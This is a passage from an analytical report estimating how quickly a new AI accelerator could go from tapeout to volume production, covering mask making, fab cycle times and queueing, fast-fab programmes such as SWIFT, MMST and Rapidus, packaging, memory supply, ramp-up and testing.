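| 50th | Day 61 | Day 85.5 | 24.5 days | Day 51 | −10 days |
| 80th | Day 91 | Day 130.5 | 39.5 days | Day 75 | −16 days |

At the normal speed, the wafers never wait for a mask. Waiting for the full set would have delayed their start to day 91, so starting early saves 79 days. Only the first mask is on the critical path, so halving the time for the other 79 masks would not finish the wafers any sooner.

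At the faster speed, the wafers catch up with the mask shop almost immediately. They then have to wait for each new mask, and reach the last layer about 16 days later than they could have. The wafers stall at layer $i$ if

$$M_i > S + (i-1)d$$

where $M_i$ is the day on which mask $i$ arrives, $S$ is the day the wafers start and $d$ is the number of days per layer. If masks arrive at a steady rate, the mask shop has to finish at least $1/d$ of them per day. That is 1.25 a day for the faster fab in the table. A fab that took a quarter of a day per layer would need four a day, which would take at least two writing machines working on nothing else.

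Assuming a steady rate is optimistic, because some masks fail. The eBeam Initiative's 2020 release reported a 91% yield for EUV masks, so a set with 25 of them would have only about a 9% chance of having no failures. Remaking a mask from scratch takes another 12 days. In the slower fab, the 25th mask and all later ones have enough margin to absorb that delay, but the early masks do not. If the first ten were all EUV masks, there would be a 61% chance that at least one failed and held up the wafers.

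A company in a hurry could order two copies of each early mask. If failures were independent, the chance that both copies of at least one of the ten masks would fail is about 8%. Fabs need spare EUV masks anyway, to keep production running while they clean and check the others. Spares would not help if both copies had the same error in their data, and data errors were common in the 2017 survey.

### How short the wait could get

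Today's estimate is two weeks if the foundry corrects the first layer in a day or two, and four weeks if correction takes two weeks, as Nvidia says it does for some masks on CPUs. Nvidia says that cuLitho can process such masks overnight, so a foundry that used it for an urgent chip should need close to two weeks.

Most of the 12-day turnaround is probably waiting and repeated work. Writing the mask takes about 12 hours, and two optical scans together take about eight. Data preparation adds up to another 21 hours, though faster computing should reduce that. With overnight correction, the total is a little over two days. Etching, cleaning, measurement and a repair might add another day. Without the waiting and repeated work, the first mask would therefore take a minimum of about three days from tapeout.

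Mask makers do not publish how fast they can deliver a single mask at top priority. Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that many customers now worry more about cycle time than cost, which suggests that paying more does not easily get masks sooner at the moment. The minimum at an existing plant is plausibly about a week, if the blanks are ready and the first mask passes. A purpose-built mask shop that kept machines idle for the order might take four or five days.

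## How fast can a wafer be processed?

The wafers for an advanced chip normally spend about four months in the fab, mostly waiting. Getting the first mask takes only two to four weeks. An urgent batch in an existing fab could probably get through in about two months. A fab designed for speed might need about three weeks, but nobody has yet made an advanced chip that quickly.

### Layers and days

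A simple way to estimate cycle time is

$$T = N d$$

where $N$ is the number of mask layers and $d$ is the average number of days per layer. A layer here includes the patterning pass and all the deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement that go with it. Across the industry, fabs average about 36 hours per layer. With the 80 layers assumed for the mask set, that gives 120 days. With 60 layers it would be 90.

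Other estimates are similar. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, wrote in 2021 that advanced processes take 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days). Wong and colleagues gave three to four months in 2026. Rapidus uses 120 days as the norm for 2-nanometre chips, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). That matches the industry average, although Rapidus markets itself on speed and so benefits from a slow benchmark.

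### Why wafers wait

Wafers travel through the fab in lots of up to 25, in sealed boxes that automatic carriers move between machines. Each lot returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, because every layer needs patterning, etching and cleaning. On each visit, it may have to wait behind other lots.

Fabs could avoid most of these queues by buying more machines, but a single EUV scanner costs roughly $200 million, and its owner wants it running all the time. A machine that is nearly always busy has no spare time to catch up after a breakdown or a cluster of arrivals, so its queue grows. A simplified version of a standard queueing formula shows how quickly:

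$$T = R\left(1 + V\,\frac{u}{1-u}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the raw process time and $u$ is the share of time the machines are busy. $V$ measures irregularity, from 0 if every lot arrives on schedule and every machine works at a constant pace, to 1 if the timing is random.

For example, if the cycle time is 120 days, the machines are busy 90% of the time and $V$ is 0.25, the raw process time is 37 days and the waiting time is 83. If the fab started fewer wafers, so that the machines were busy 80% of the time, the cycle time would fall to 74 days and output would fall by only 11%. If it pushed the machines to 95%, the cycle time would rise to 212 days.

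A fab can therefore process every wafer faster by producing slightly fewer of them. Foundries have little reason to do this while demand for wafers exceeds what they can supply.

AI might shorten the wait without this loss of output. Software that could predict breakdowns and send each lot to a machine about to become free would reduce $V$. Halving $V$ in the example would cut the cycle time from 120 days to 78. The real gain would probably be smaller, because fabs already schedule lots by computer and some breakdowns are hard to predict.

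Machines that process many wafers at once cause more delay. Intel, Samsung and TSMC process wafers in batches for oxidation, ion implantation, cleaning and annealing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Suppose a furnace holds four lots and one lot arrives every hour. The first lot waits three hours for the furnace to fill. When the furnace finishes, all four lots reach the next machine together, and three have to wait their turn.

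Wafers also wait for the rest of their own lot. If a machine handles one wafer at a time and takes two minutes for each, a lot of 25 spends 50 minutes there, and each wafer spends 48 of them waiting. Engineers usually count the whole 50 minutes as raw process time, so smaller lots can reduce raw process time as well as queues.

### What hot lots can achieve

A hot lot skips the queue at each machine, but it still waits for the machine to finish the lot in progress, unless the fab keeps a machine free for it. The same model gives a rough estimate of the time this saves. The table assumes an average cycle time of 120 days and machines that are busy 90% of the time.

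| Share of the fab's work with priority | Cycle time with priority | Cycle time for other lots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 days | 124 days |
| 20% | 47 days | 138 days |
| 50% | 52 days | 188 days |
| 90% | 81 days | 474 days |
| 100% | 120 days | – |

The average stays at 120 days throughout because priority changes only the order of the queue, so giving every lot priority would not speed up any of them.

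The model understates the delay caused by giving a fifth of the work priority, because it leaves out the capacity that hot lots use up. Staff may run a furnace partly empty to avoid delaying a hot lot, or leave a machine idle until one arrives. Lithography machines also have to change masks more often. If this raised the machines' load from 90% to 92%, the average cycle time would rise from 120 days to 143. Fabs therefore allow only a few hot lots at a time.

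A few hot lots are enough for the first thousand units, but a million accelerators a year require 33,000 wafers, or 2,750 a month. That is 11% of the output of a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month. A foundry could prioritize that much work for a while, but its other customers would face long delays.

Foundries rarely publish hot-lot times for their newest processes. The fastest modern fabs take about 19 hours per layer, which comes to 63 days for 80 layers. The 46 days in the table is more optimistic because it ignores the lost capacity. The minimum for an existing plant is therefore probably about 60 days, or 45 at best, if the masks arrive on time.

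Priority cannot bring the cycle time below the raw process time, which is 37 days in this example. To go much faster, a fab has to process wafers differently.

### SWIFT: a memory chip in 20 hours

In the 1970s, Bill Harding, who ran manufacturing research at IBM's East Fishkill plant in New York, tried to get from bare wafer to finished circuits in under a day. For the demonstration, his group's project, SWIFT, used a memory chip that normally took many weeks to make, although its raw process time was less than 48 hours.

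Harding's engineers first shortened the process itself. Wafers that move quickly to the next step have less time to get dirty, so the engineers dropped some cleaning steps. They also sped up others, and the raw process time fell below 15 hours.

The engineers then built an automated line that handled one wafer at a time. Its machines sat in five enclosed sections, each of which did all the work between one patterning step and the next. A monorail carried the wafers between these sections and the lithography machine. Since any machine could fail, the engineers added small buffers where wafers could wait while the rest of the line kept running. Only lining up the wafer with the mask still needed a person.

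The line made five continuous runs between mid-1974 and early 1975, the longest lasting 12 days. A wafer took about 20 hours on average, including 14 hours of raw process time, so waiting accounted for only 30% of the total. The yield eventually matched the best the plant's ordinary line had achieved with the same chip. Output averaged 58 wafers a day, which is tiny by modern standards, and the equipment was not very reliable.

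The chip had only four mask layers, so SWIFT took about five hours per layer. Modern fabs are far more automated, but even the fastest take almost four times as long per layer, partly because modern layers involve more work.

### MMST: thirteen layers in three days

In 1993, Texas Instruments made a more complex chip, built at 0.35 microns, in under three days. It did this through its Microelectronics Manufacturing Science and Technology programme (MMST), which it funded with DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the US Air Force. The programme ran for five years and cost over $100 million, according to its manager, Robert Doering, in *A Few Challenges in the Evolution of Semiconductor Device/Manufacturing Technology*.

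The programme replaced every batch step with a single-wafer version. Heating was one of the hardest steps to replace because fabs usually heated many wafers together in furnaces for hours. Moslehi, Velo and colleagues developed rapid thermal processes, which heat one wafer at a time, for all the heating steps in two versions of the manufacturing process (*Microelectronics manufacturing science and technology (MMST)*, 1993). Sensors also checked wafers during processing, so computers could correct a process immediately instead of waiting for a later measurement.

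*Exploring the limits of cycle time for VLSI processing* (Doering and Reed, 1994) describes a chip that needed 13 masks and took less than 72 hours in total. Its theoretical cycle time, presumably without queues, was 17.5 hours, and the machines were altering the wafer for only 9.4 of them. The other 8.1 hours presumably went on loading, moving and measuring.

Even in a programme dedicated to speed, about three-quarters of the 72 hours was waiting or other delay. That share was much lower for SWIFT, which made a simpler chip on a production line built for it.

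Seventy-two hours for 13 layers is 5.5 hours per layer. Helms (2000), in *Fab Automation*, rounded this to six and believed it was still the world record for a complex chip. Helms ran silicon research at Texas Instruments, where an ordinary 25-wafer lot then took just under 18 hours per layer. The fastest fabs today are no quicker than that, though each layer is harder to make.

Doering predicted that virtually all chip production could use single-wafer processing by the end of the 1990s. Helms expected hot lots to take less than a week by about 2010. Single-wafer processing did spread, but the big manufacturers still use batches for several steps, and chips now have far more layers. Finishing an 80-layer chip in a week would allow about two hours per layer.

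### Rapidus: 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots

Rapidus is building on MMST's approach at its plant in Hokkaido, which uses single-wafer machines even for the oxidation, cleaning and annealing that its rivals do in batches. At the Hot Chips conference in 2025, the company said this would cut the cycle time for 2-nanometre chips from the usual 120 days to 50. It promised 15 days for hot lots, van Gerven reported.

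With 80 layers, 50 days is 15 hours per layer, only about a fifth faster than the best modern fabs. It also agrees with a simulation that Ishimaru presented from a 2000 conference paper. Replacing all the batch machines with single-wafer ones cut the simulated cycle time by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. A 60% cut would bring 120 days down to 48. Fabs have changed a lot since 2000, but the simulation does make 50 days look achievable.

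Rapidus's 15-day target for hot lots is much more ambitious. It works out to 4.5 hours per layer, so Rapidus would have to beat the MMST record by about a fifth, with a far more complicated process. This may be possible, because machines and automation have improved since 1993, but the fab would have to control breakdowns and queues extremely well.

Rapidus has not yet demonstrated either figure on a finished product. By July 2025 it had made prototype transistors with the expected electrical characteristics, but much less of the process has to work to make a single transistor than to make a complete chip. A year later, Rapidus had still not published a yield, and no customer had committed to a large order (Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, November 2026) described problems with static random-access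 memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor.

Rapidus has since delayed its high-performance chips for AI data centres, the ones most relevant here, to fiscal 2028 or later, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). It still plans to start making standard 2-nanometre chips between October 2027 and March 2028. Rapidus attributes the delay to customers asking for more performance, which means reworking the design kit. 环球网 (2026), in a Chinese account of the delay titled *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货*, reports that the company also has trouble with the techniques it needs for stable mass production. Rapidus is therefore unlikely to produce an accelerator in volume before April 2028, and until then its cycle times for such chips will remain targets.

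### What these speeds would mean for 80 layers

The table converts each of these speeds into the time an 80-layer chip would take.

| Basis | Hours per layer | Days for 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 36 | 120 |
| Fastest modern fabs | 19 | 63 |
| Texas Instruments in 2000, 25-wafer lots | 18 | 60 |
| Rapidus target | 15 | 50 |
| MMST, achieved | 6 | 20 |
| SWIFT, achieved | 5 | 17 |
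| Rapidus target for hot lots | 4.5 | 15 |
| MMST, theoretical | 1.35 | 4.5 |
| MMST, altering the wafer only | 0.72 | 2.4 |

The rows based on SWIFT and MMST assume that a modern layer takes no longer than one did in 1975 or 1993. It probably takes longer, because the fab does more work between masks. The transistors in a 2-nanometre chip are stacks of thin silicon sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. To make them, the fab grows alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave gaps for the gate. Many of these steps need no mask of their own, so they add hours without adding to the layer count.

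Some films on the wafer must be extremely even, so machines build them up one atomic layer at a time, which is slow. Wafers also need more measuring and cleaning than they did in 1993, because they are larger and their smaller features leave less room for error. Exposure is not the bottleneck, since a modern EUV scanner can handle around 200 wafers an hour.

Doering and Reed seem to have expected some of this. They estimated that advanced chips could take about two hours per layer under ideal conditions with no queues, compared with the 1.35 hours implied by their experiment. At two hours per layer, 80 layers would take 6.7 days.

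Counting steps instead of layers gives a similar answer. A process with 2,000 steps, in line with the "thousands" that Wong and colleagues mention, would take just under seven days if a wafer spent five minutes on each step, including the move to the next machine. The step count and the time per step are both guesses, and some steps take much longer than five minutes. But the agreement between the two estimates suggests that the minimum process time is about a week, and probably between 4.5 days and two weeks.

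The minimum for a purpose-built fab also has to allow for breakdowns and some queueing. If waiting made up only 30% of the total, as it did in SWIFT, a raw process time of one week would become a cycle time of ten days. That is very optimistic for a process with so many more steps than SWIFT's. At the pace MMST achieved, the cycle time would be 20 days, or 30 days if modern layers took 50% longer. About 20 days is a sensible central estimate, but no one has shown that it is possible with an advanced process. The mask shop would also have to deliver four masks a day to keep up.

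### What the extra speed costs

Single-wafer machines usually process fewer wafers per hour than batch machines. For example, a furnace that treats 100 wafers in five hours averages 20 wafers an hour. A single-wafer chamber that takes five minutes per wafer would average 12, so a fab would need five chambers to replace three furnaces. But each wafer would be finished in five minutes instead of five hours, and would not have to wait for a batch to fill.

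The machines are also more complex and expensive, as Tom's Hardware points out, and moving wafers individually takes more coordination. Rapidus hopes to recover the cost through better yields, because it can measure each wafer and adjust the settings for the next one.

Keeping queues short is also expensive, because it requires more machines. In the queueing model, a fab whose machines were busy only half the time would have a cycle time of 46 days instead of 120, before any gain from single-wafer processing, but it would need 1.8 times as many machines for the same output. That would be hard to justify for a company selling chips at ordinary margins, but might be worthwhile for one that expected a much better accelerator to earn billions of dollars a month.

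A cheaper option would be to make samples and urgent fixes on a small, fast line and leave volume production to ordinary fabs. Helms thought single-wafer lots were impractical for most finished products but useful for prototypes and for finding faults. But the small line would have to run exactly the same process as the large fabs. Otherwise engineers would need to adapt the design and test it again, which could easily use up the time saved.

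### Terafab, and everything under one roof

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a fast line of this kind as part of Terafab, their chipmaking venture in Texas. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, wants a research fab in Austin to make masks, process wafers, package the chips and test them in one building. Engineers could then test a chip, revise the masks and try again in what Musk called "an incredibly fast recursive loop" (Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*).

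The research fab's goal is to make and test about ten designs a year, according to 环球市场播报's *马斯克：特斯拉、SpaceX计划依托Terafab每年测试10套芯片设计* (2026). Musk specified that these are test designs, not products in volume production. The annual rate doesn't establish how long each design takes. The fab would have about 36 days per design if it finished each one before starting the next, but each could take four months if it worked on three or four at a time.

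NeuronFeed's *Musk Unveils $20B Terafab Chip Factory in Austin* attributes a more specific figure to Musk, a turnaround of less than one week, but does not quote him directly. This is not realistic for a complete 80-layer chip. A week from bare wafer to finished wafer would leave 2.1 hours per layer, about the same as Doering and Reed's ideal without queues. If the week had to include making new masks, the first would take at least three days, leaving at most 1.2 hours per layer, which is less than MMST's theoretical time. A week is more plausible for a small change to the top few layers of wiring, using partly finished wafers that the fab had kept in stock.

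Rapidus has a similar plan to connect design, wafer processing, packaging and testing (Li, 2026, *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy*). Its targets of 50 and 15 days appear to cover wafer processing alone, and it does not seem to have published a firm figure for the whole sequence. Putting everything on one site would save shipping time and make it easier to give one design priority throughout. But shipping takes days and wafer processing takes months, so most of the time saved would still have to come from faster processing.

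Terafab also has to get its process working. On a call in October, Musk said Terafab aimed to have a working SRAM test chip in about May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called these dates "very aggressive", and his companies have missed many earlier targets (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). The test chip would be the first chance to measure how long the research fab takes to process a wafer, although a simple memory circuit could need far fewer layers than an accelerator.

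## How long do packaging, memory and the production ramp add?

Packaging and testing take about ten weeks after the wafers are finished, or perhaps five for an urgent batch. Ramping to full output takes longer, about nine months for a new AI chip at TSMC. A chip that reuses an established process and package could probably ramp in about three months, but only if its owner can divert packaging capacity and memory from an older product.

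### From finished wafer to finished accelerator

Testing starts while the dies are still part of the wafer. A machine presses a probe card, which carries thousands of fine contacts, against each die and runs electrical tests. Another machine then cuts the wafer into separate dies (dicing), and only the dies that passed go on to packaging.

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps of CoWoS-S, the variant whose interposer is a single piece of silicon.

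1. Making the interposer. The factory takes a blank silicon wafer, etches deep holes in it and fills them with copper, so that power and signals can pass through. It adds layers of wiring to connect the dies with each other, then tiny copper pillars tipped with solder. An interposer has no transistors.
2. Attaching the dies. A machine places processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that joins them. Resin fills the gaps underneath, and a second bake hardens it.
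3. Moulding and thinning. More resin encases the dies. The factory polishes the top flat, turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about 100 micrometres, which exposes the copper in the holes.
4. Mounting on the substrate. The factory puts larger solder bumps on the exposed side, cuts the wafer into individual packages and solders each one to a substrate. The substrate is a small, dense circuit board that links the package to the rest of the computer.

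For the final test, engineers put each finished package in a socket and check that it works at the intended speed and power.

Packaging companies rarely publish times for the separate steps. The best figures for the whole sequence come from *Methodology*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote for its estimates of who uses the world's supply of AI chip components. It gives one to four weeks for wafer test and dicing, then about eight weeks for CoWoS, final assembly and final test. Epoch estimates a total of about ten weeks from finished wafer to shipped accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14. These are typical durations from industry sources, and Epoch notes that they would be wrong if TSMC gave AI chips priority.

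Much of the ten weeks is probably waiting. Solder melts in minutes and resin hardens in hours. Testing is slower, since one tester would need ten hours for a 60-die wafer at ten minutes per die. Allowing a day each for wafer test, dicing, attaching the dies, moulding and thinning, mounting, and final test gives a minimum processing time of about six days. The daily allowances are guesses, but even if all of them doubled, the total would be under two weeks.

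No public figures show how long CoWoS packaging takes for hot lots, which are given priority over other work. If priority halved the time, as it roughly does for wafers, the minimum in an existing plant would be about five weeks. A purpose-built line would take about two weeks if packages spent as much time waiting as being processed. Rapidus comes closest to building such a line. It is running pilot packaging lines at its fab, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, but it has not shown how fast they are.

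### Parts that can wait on a shelf

Only some parts of an accelerator have to wait for the new design, and suppliers can make the others months earlier if the designers keep to an established size and connection layout.

| Part | What it depends on | Can suppliers make it before tapeout? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die | The new design | No |
| Dies for communicating with other chips | The interface between dies | Yes, if the new chip reuses them |
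| HBM stacks | The memory standard | Yes |
| Interposer | The positions of the dies and their contacts | Only if these stay the same |
| Substrate | The package's size and connections | Only if these stay the same |
| Probe card | The contacts on the processor die | Only if these stay the same |
| Test socket | The package's outline and connections | Only if these stay the same |

Memory is the easiest part to stockpile, and companies already do it. In late 2024, Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM before American export controls took effect. Epoch quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung alone shipped them around 7 million stacks that December. Nvidia also seems to keep some in reserve. It held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch assumes that GPUs account for 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory and that HBM makes up half of the GPU materials. That would be about $1.4 billion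 of memory, or three weeks' supply at Nvidia's average rate of use in 2025.

Stockpiled memory is useful only if the new chip is compatible with it. A processor designed to connect to HBM4 cannot use the previous generation, HBM3E, so a company that wants to swap designs quickly has to choose the memory first.

Splitting the processor into several smaller dies (chiplets) also leaves less to make from scratch. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in 2024 that only the logic die needs a completely new design, while parts such as the input and output circuits can stay on existing processes (TrendForce). A company could stock the dies for those parts and pair them with each new logic die.

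An interposer with new wiring need not cause a delay either. The factory can make it while the fab processes the processor wafers, and the interposer has far fewer layers than the processor. Ten patterning passes at the usual day and a half each would take 15 days.

### The price of a new layout

A new connection layout requires a new probe card, socket, substrate and interposer. Today's design teams can order these before tapeout because they settle the contact positions while still working on the circuits. If AI finishes the whole design in days, suppliers lose that head start.

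The wafers then have to wait for the probe card if

$$L > M + W$$

where $L$ is the probe card's lead time, $M$ is the time from tapeout to the first wafer start, and $W$ is the time in the fab. Public lead times for probe cards on the newest chips are hard to find, so the table tries six weeks and twelve, both counted from tapeout.

| Pace | First wafers finished | Wait with a 6-week lead time | Wait with a 12-week lead time |
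|---|---|---|---|
| Today's normal pace | Day 141 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing-plant minimum | Day 67 | 0 | 17 days |
| Purpose-built minimum | Day 25 | 17 days | 59 days |

At the normal pace, nobody would notice if a probe card were slow to arrive, but in a purpose-built fab the delay could add more time than the wafers take to make. The same is true of substrates, although the factory needs them a week or two later.

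Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the contact layout in the specification and having the AI design the chip to fit it. The AI could then not move the memory connections or add more, but a company in a hurry would probably accept that limit. Designers could instead order a probe card as soon as the AI has placed the contacts, even if it is still refining the logic, but that saves days at most when the whole design takes only a few weeks.

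A new type of package can add much more than a few weeks. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which went into production in 2024, introduced CoWoS-L, a variant of CoWoS packaging for joining several large dies. Its yields were low at first, and Nvidia had to change a mask before they recovered in late 2024. Epoch still models CoWoS-L yields in 2025 as below the 95% to 99% range for the older CoWoS-S.

TSMC has since become much better at large packages. Its newest CoWoS has 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and yields were above 98% by May 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). By August, some customers' products had reached 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). A failed package usually wastes the good processor dies and memory inside it, so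 raising yields further would still save parts and money, but with yields already this high it would not save time.

### What fell from seven quarters to three

People in the industry often cite a speech Jun He gave in Taipei in September 2025 to show how fast a new AI chip can reach volume production. Newspaper reports of the speech differed on what had become faster.

News reports differ on which period TSMC has cut to three quarters. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025) paraphrases a Liberty Times report that the time "from design finalization to mass production and packaging" fell from seven quarters to three. That period runs from around tapeout to the start of mass production. Taipei Times, in an article reproduced on SemiWiki, applied the figure to the ramp instead, reporting that TSMC has to go from zero to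 peak output in three quarters, 30% less time than before. Economic Daily News also used the figure for the time to reach peak packaging capacity.

These figures cannot all describe the same interval. A fall from seven quarters to three is a 57% cut, while a 30% cut that ends at three quarters must start from about 4.3. Perhaps Jun He gave both figures and each newspaper reported one.

The Liberty Times version, at nine months, is plausible for a chip that needs no respin. At today's normal pace, the wait for the first masks takes about three weeks, wafer processing 17, and packaging and test ten. That leaves nine of the 39 weeks for bring-up, qualification and everything else. This is tight, but the nine-month total is close to Rubin's ten months from package tapeout to first shipments.

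If the Taipei Times version is also right, the ramp takes up to nine more months, and full output arrives about 18 months after tapeout. OpenAI's plan for Jalapeño is slower, with most of the output due about two years after tapeout. Wei allowed one to two years for the ramp alone. Added to the same first nine months, that would put full output 21 to 33 months after tapeout.

In August 2026, Jun He said that working with suppliers earlier had cut the time to develop each CoWoS generation from about two years to one, and the overall timeline by up to three quarters. This is the time to develop a new kind of package, so it does not replace the 2025 figure for a new chip. In September, he said that packaging had been advancing by about one generation a year and that companies could no longer do the development steps one after another (SETN's *台灣3DIC先進封裝聯盟 圓形轉方形趨勢*).

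TSMC achieves these times by ordering packaging equipment while the chip is still in development and adjusting the machines later. For future packages, it plans to publish the technical conditions six quarters before production so that suppliers can prepare. TSMC could not have prepared this way for a chip that AI designed in a week, unless the chip fitted a package already prepared for someone else.

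### How yield climbs

A ramp takes time partly because the first wafers contain fewer good dies than later ones. Some of the losses come from random defects, such as specks of dust. The simplest model of these is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $Y$ is the share of dies without a defect, $A$ is the die's area and $D$ is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The largest printable die has an area of 8.58 square centimetres. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 8% of such dies would work, or about five out of 60. At 0.08, half of them would, as the earlier wafer counts assumed. Real accelerators do somewhat better, because designers include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones.

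Random defects depend mainly on the process and the machines, so a new chip on an established process benefits from what the fab has learned on earlier products. On a new process, the fab has to bring $D$ down first. TSMC has already done the hardest part of this for its 2-nanometre process. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reports that yields are higher than they were for the 3-nanometre process at the same age.

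Other losses depend on the design. A particular arrangement of wires may print badly, or a circuit may be too slow on wafers that are slightly off target. A faultless design would prevent most of these losses, but only if the foundry's models predicted them correctly. An AI that reused patterns from chips already in production would be less risky than one that invented its own.

Futurum estimates that chips on mature processes used to reach commercial yield three to six months after tapeout, and that chips on advanced processes now normally take about a year. It gives no data for either figure, and the second probably mixes new processes with established ones. Rapidus hopes its single-wafer machines will bring the time back down to three to six months.

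On an advanced process at the normal pace, the first finished wafers arrive about 20 weeks after tapeout. If commercial yield takes a year from tapeout, the remaining 32 weeks are enough for about two more rounds of wafers at 17 weeks each. If it takes three to six months, there is time for little more than the first round. Yield improves faster if wafers move through the fab faster, because two rounds of 60 days take four months instead of eight. Engineers can speed this up further by starting a new lot every week with slightly different settings, but they still have to wait for each lot to come out before they learn from it.

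For a chip on an established process and package, one extra round may be enough. In existing plants, that round would take about three months, with 60 days for the wafers and five weeks for packaging and test. A purpose-built plant could do it in five weeks. If the first wafers were good enough, the extra round would be unnecessary and output could go straight to the full rate, so the minimum process time for the ramp is zero.

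The company already receives chips during a ramp. Suppose output rises steadily over nine months to a rate of a million accelerators a year.

| Months since the ramp began | Monthly rate | Total produced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28,000 | 42,000 |
| 6 | 56,000 | 167,000 |
| 9 | 83,000 | 375,000 |

Starting at the full rate would have produced 750,000 accelerators by month nine. The slow ramp produces 375,000 fewer, the same shortfall as a delay of four and a half months followed by an instant jump to full output. In terms of total chips produced, cutting the ramp from nine months to three would therefore save about three months, not six.

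### When a shortage becomes a delay

Accelerators were in short supply throughout 2025 and 2026, but a shortage limits the industry's total output. It delays a new chip only if that chip cannot replace an older one in production. A company that already has the capacity to package a thousand chips a week can switch that capacity to a new design the week it is ready.

Epoch estimated how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used in 2025.

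| Input | Share used by the four in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 90% | Still a bottleneck in August |
| CoWoS | About 87% | Still short in September |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 10% | Now short as well |

A shorter analysis by Epoch AI puts the shares at over 90% for both HBM and CoWoS and about 12% for logic, which leads to the same conclusion, that packaging and memory were the limits in 2025. The two tightened at different times. The four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter but 84% in the last, after TSMC expanded it, while their share of HBM had reached 97% by the last quarter.

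Wafers also became scarce in 2026. In January TSMC's management called its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that both wafers and packaging were tight by July. Wei described CoWoS that month as "extremely tight" (Flora Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Jun He was more optimistic in August, saying, "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close," but expected memory and substrates to stay short for the next few years.

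Capacity does move, both between one company's products and between companies. During 2025 Nvidia moved its wafers, memory and packaging from the older Hopper GPUs to Blackwell, and by the last quarter one Blackwell model, the B300, made up 63% of its unit sales. According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), TSMC gave Amazon's chip designers more 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 as they taped out more AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to grow in 2027 and Nvidia's to shrink (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

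This works only if the old and new chips are similar enough. In mid-2025, stocks of chips in CoWoS-S packages were building up while CoWoS-L was still in short supply. A company with spare CoWoS-S capacity could not simply have used it for a Blackwell-style package.

Nvidia could replace one of its own chips more easily than anyone else, since it used about 59% of CoWoS and 69% of HBM in 2025, but a newcomer has no existing chip to replace. If a newcomer wanted a million accelerators a year, each with one full-size processor die and eight memory stacks, it would need 50,000 interposer wafers a year, at about 20 packages per wafer. That is slightly less than AMD used in 2025 and about 4% of the capacity Epoch expects at the end of 2026. It would also need 8 million memory stacks, a fifth of the 40 million a year that TSMC was using when Jun He spoke in 2025. Memory would probably be harder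 to get than packaging, especially as CoWoS output may reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to market rumours reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

The newcomer could try to outbid another customer. If that failed, it would have to wait for new capacity. According to Chen, packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and a headline in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives eight months. At the existing-plant minimum, the first dies would be ready for packaging about two and a half months after tapeout. Even if the company ordered the machines on the day of tapeout, the dies would wait another four and a half to six and a half months for them to arrive, plus the time to install them.

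## How much testing must come before volume production?

A company that completes the conventional reliability tests needs about two months between receiving its first packaged chips and deciding to deploy. A company using its own chips could reasonably deploy them after two or three weeks and finish the tests while they are in use. AI can speed up the search for design faults, but the main reliability test takes 1,000 hours because it ages real chips.

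### Three activities called testing

Engineers use the word "testing" for three activities that answer different questions.

| Activity | Question | Chips tested | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up and characterisation | Does the design work, and at what speeds, voltages and temperatures? | Tens to hundreds | Finding and explaining faults |
| Reliability qualification | Will the product last? | Several hundred | Hours of stress |
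| Unit screening | Is this particular chip sound? | All of them | Number of test machines |

Wang draws the same distinctions and warns that passing one kind of test is no evidence of passing another. A chip with a flawless design can still have a broken wire, and a chip that works when new can wear out within a year.

### Bring-up can take days

Engineers first check that the chip draws the right amount of power and responds to simple commands. They then get its clocks and memory links running, load the firmware and try real programs.

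Testing can go quickly if the software is ready. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) reports that AI models were running on the company's new 3-nanometre accelerator within days of the first packaged part arriving. It also reports that getting from first silicon to the first data-centre rack took less than half as long as in comparable programmes, but it doesn't name those programmes or give the number of weeks. Microsoft credits an environment that modelled the chip, network and software together long before the chip existed.

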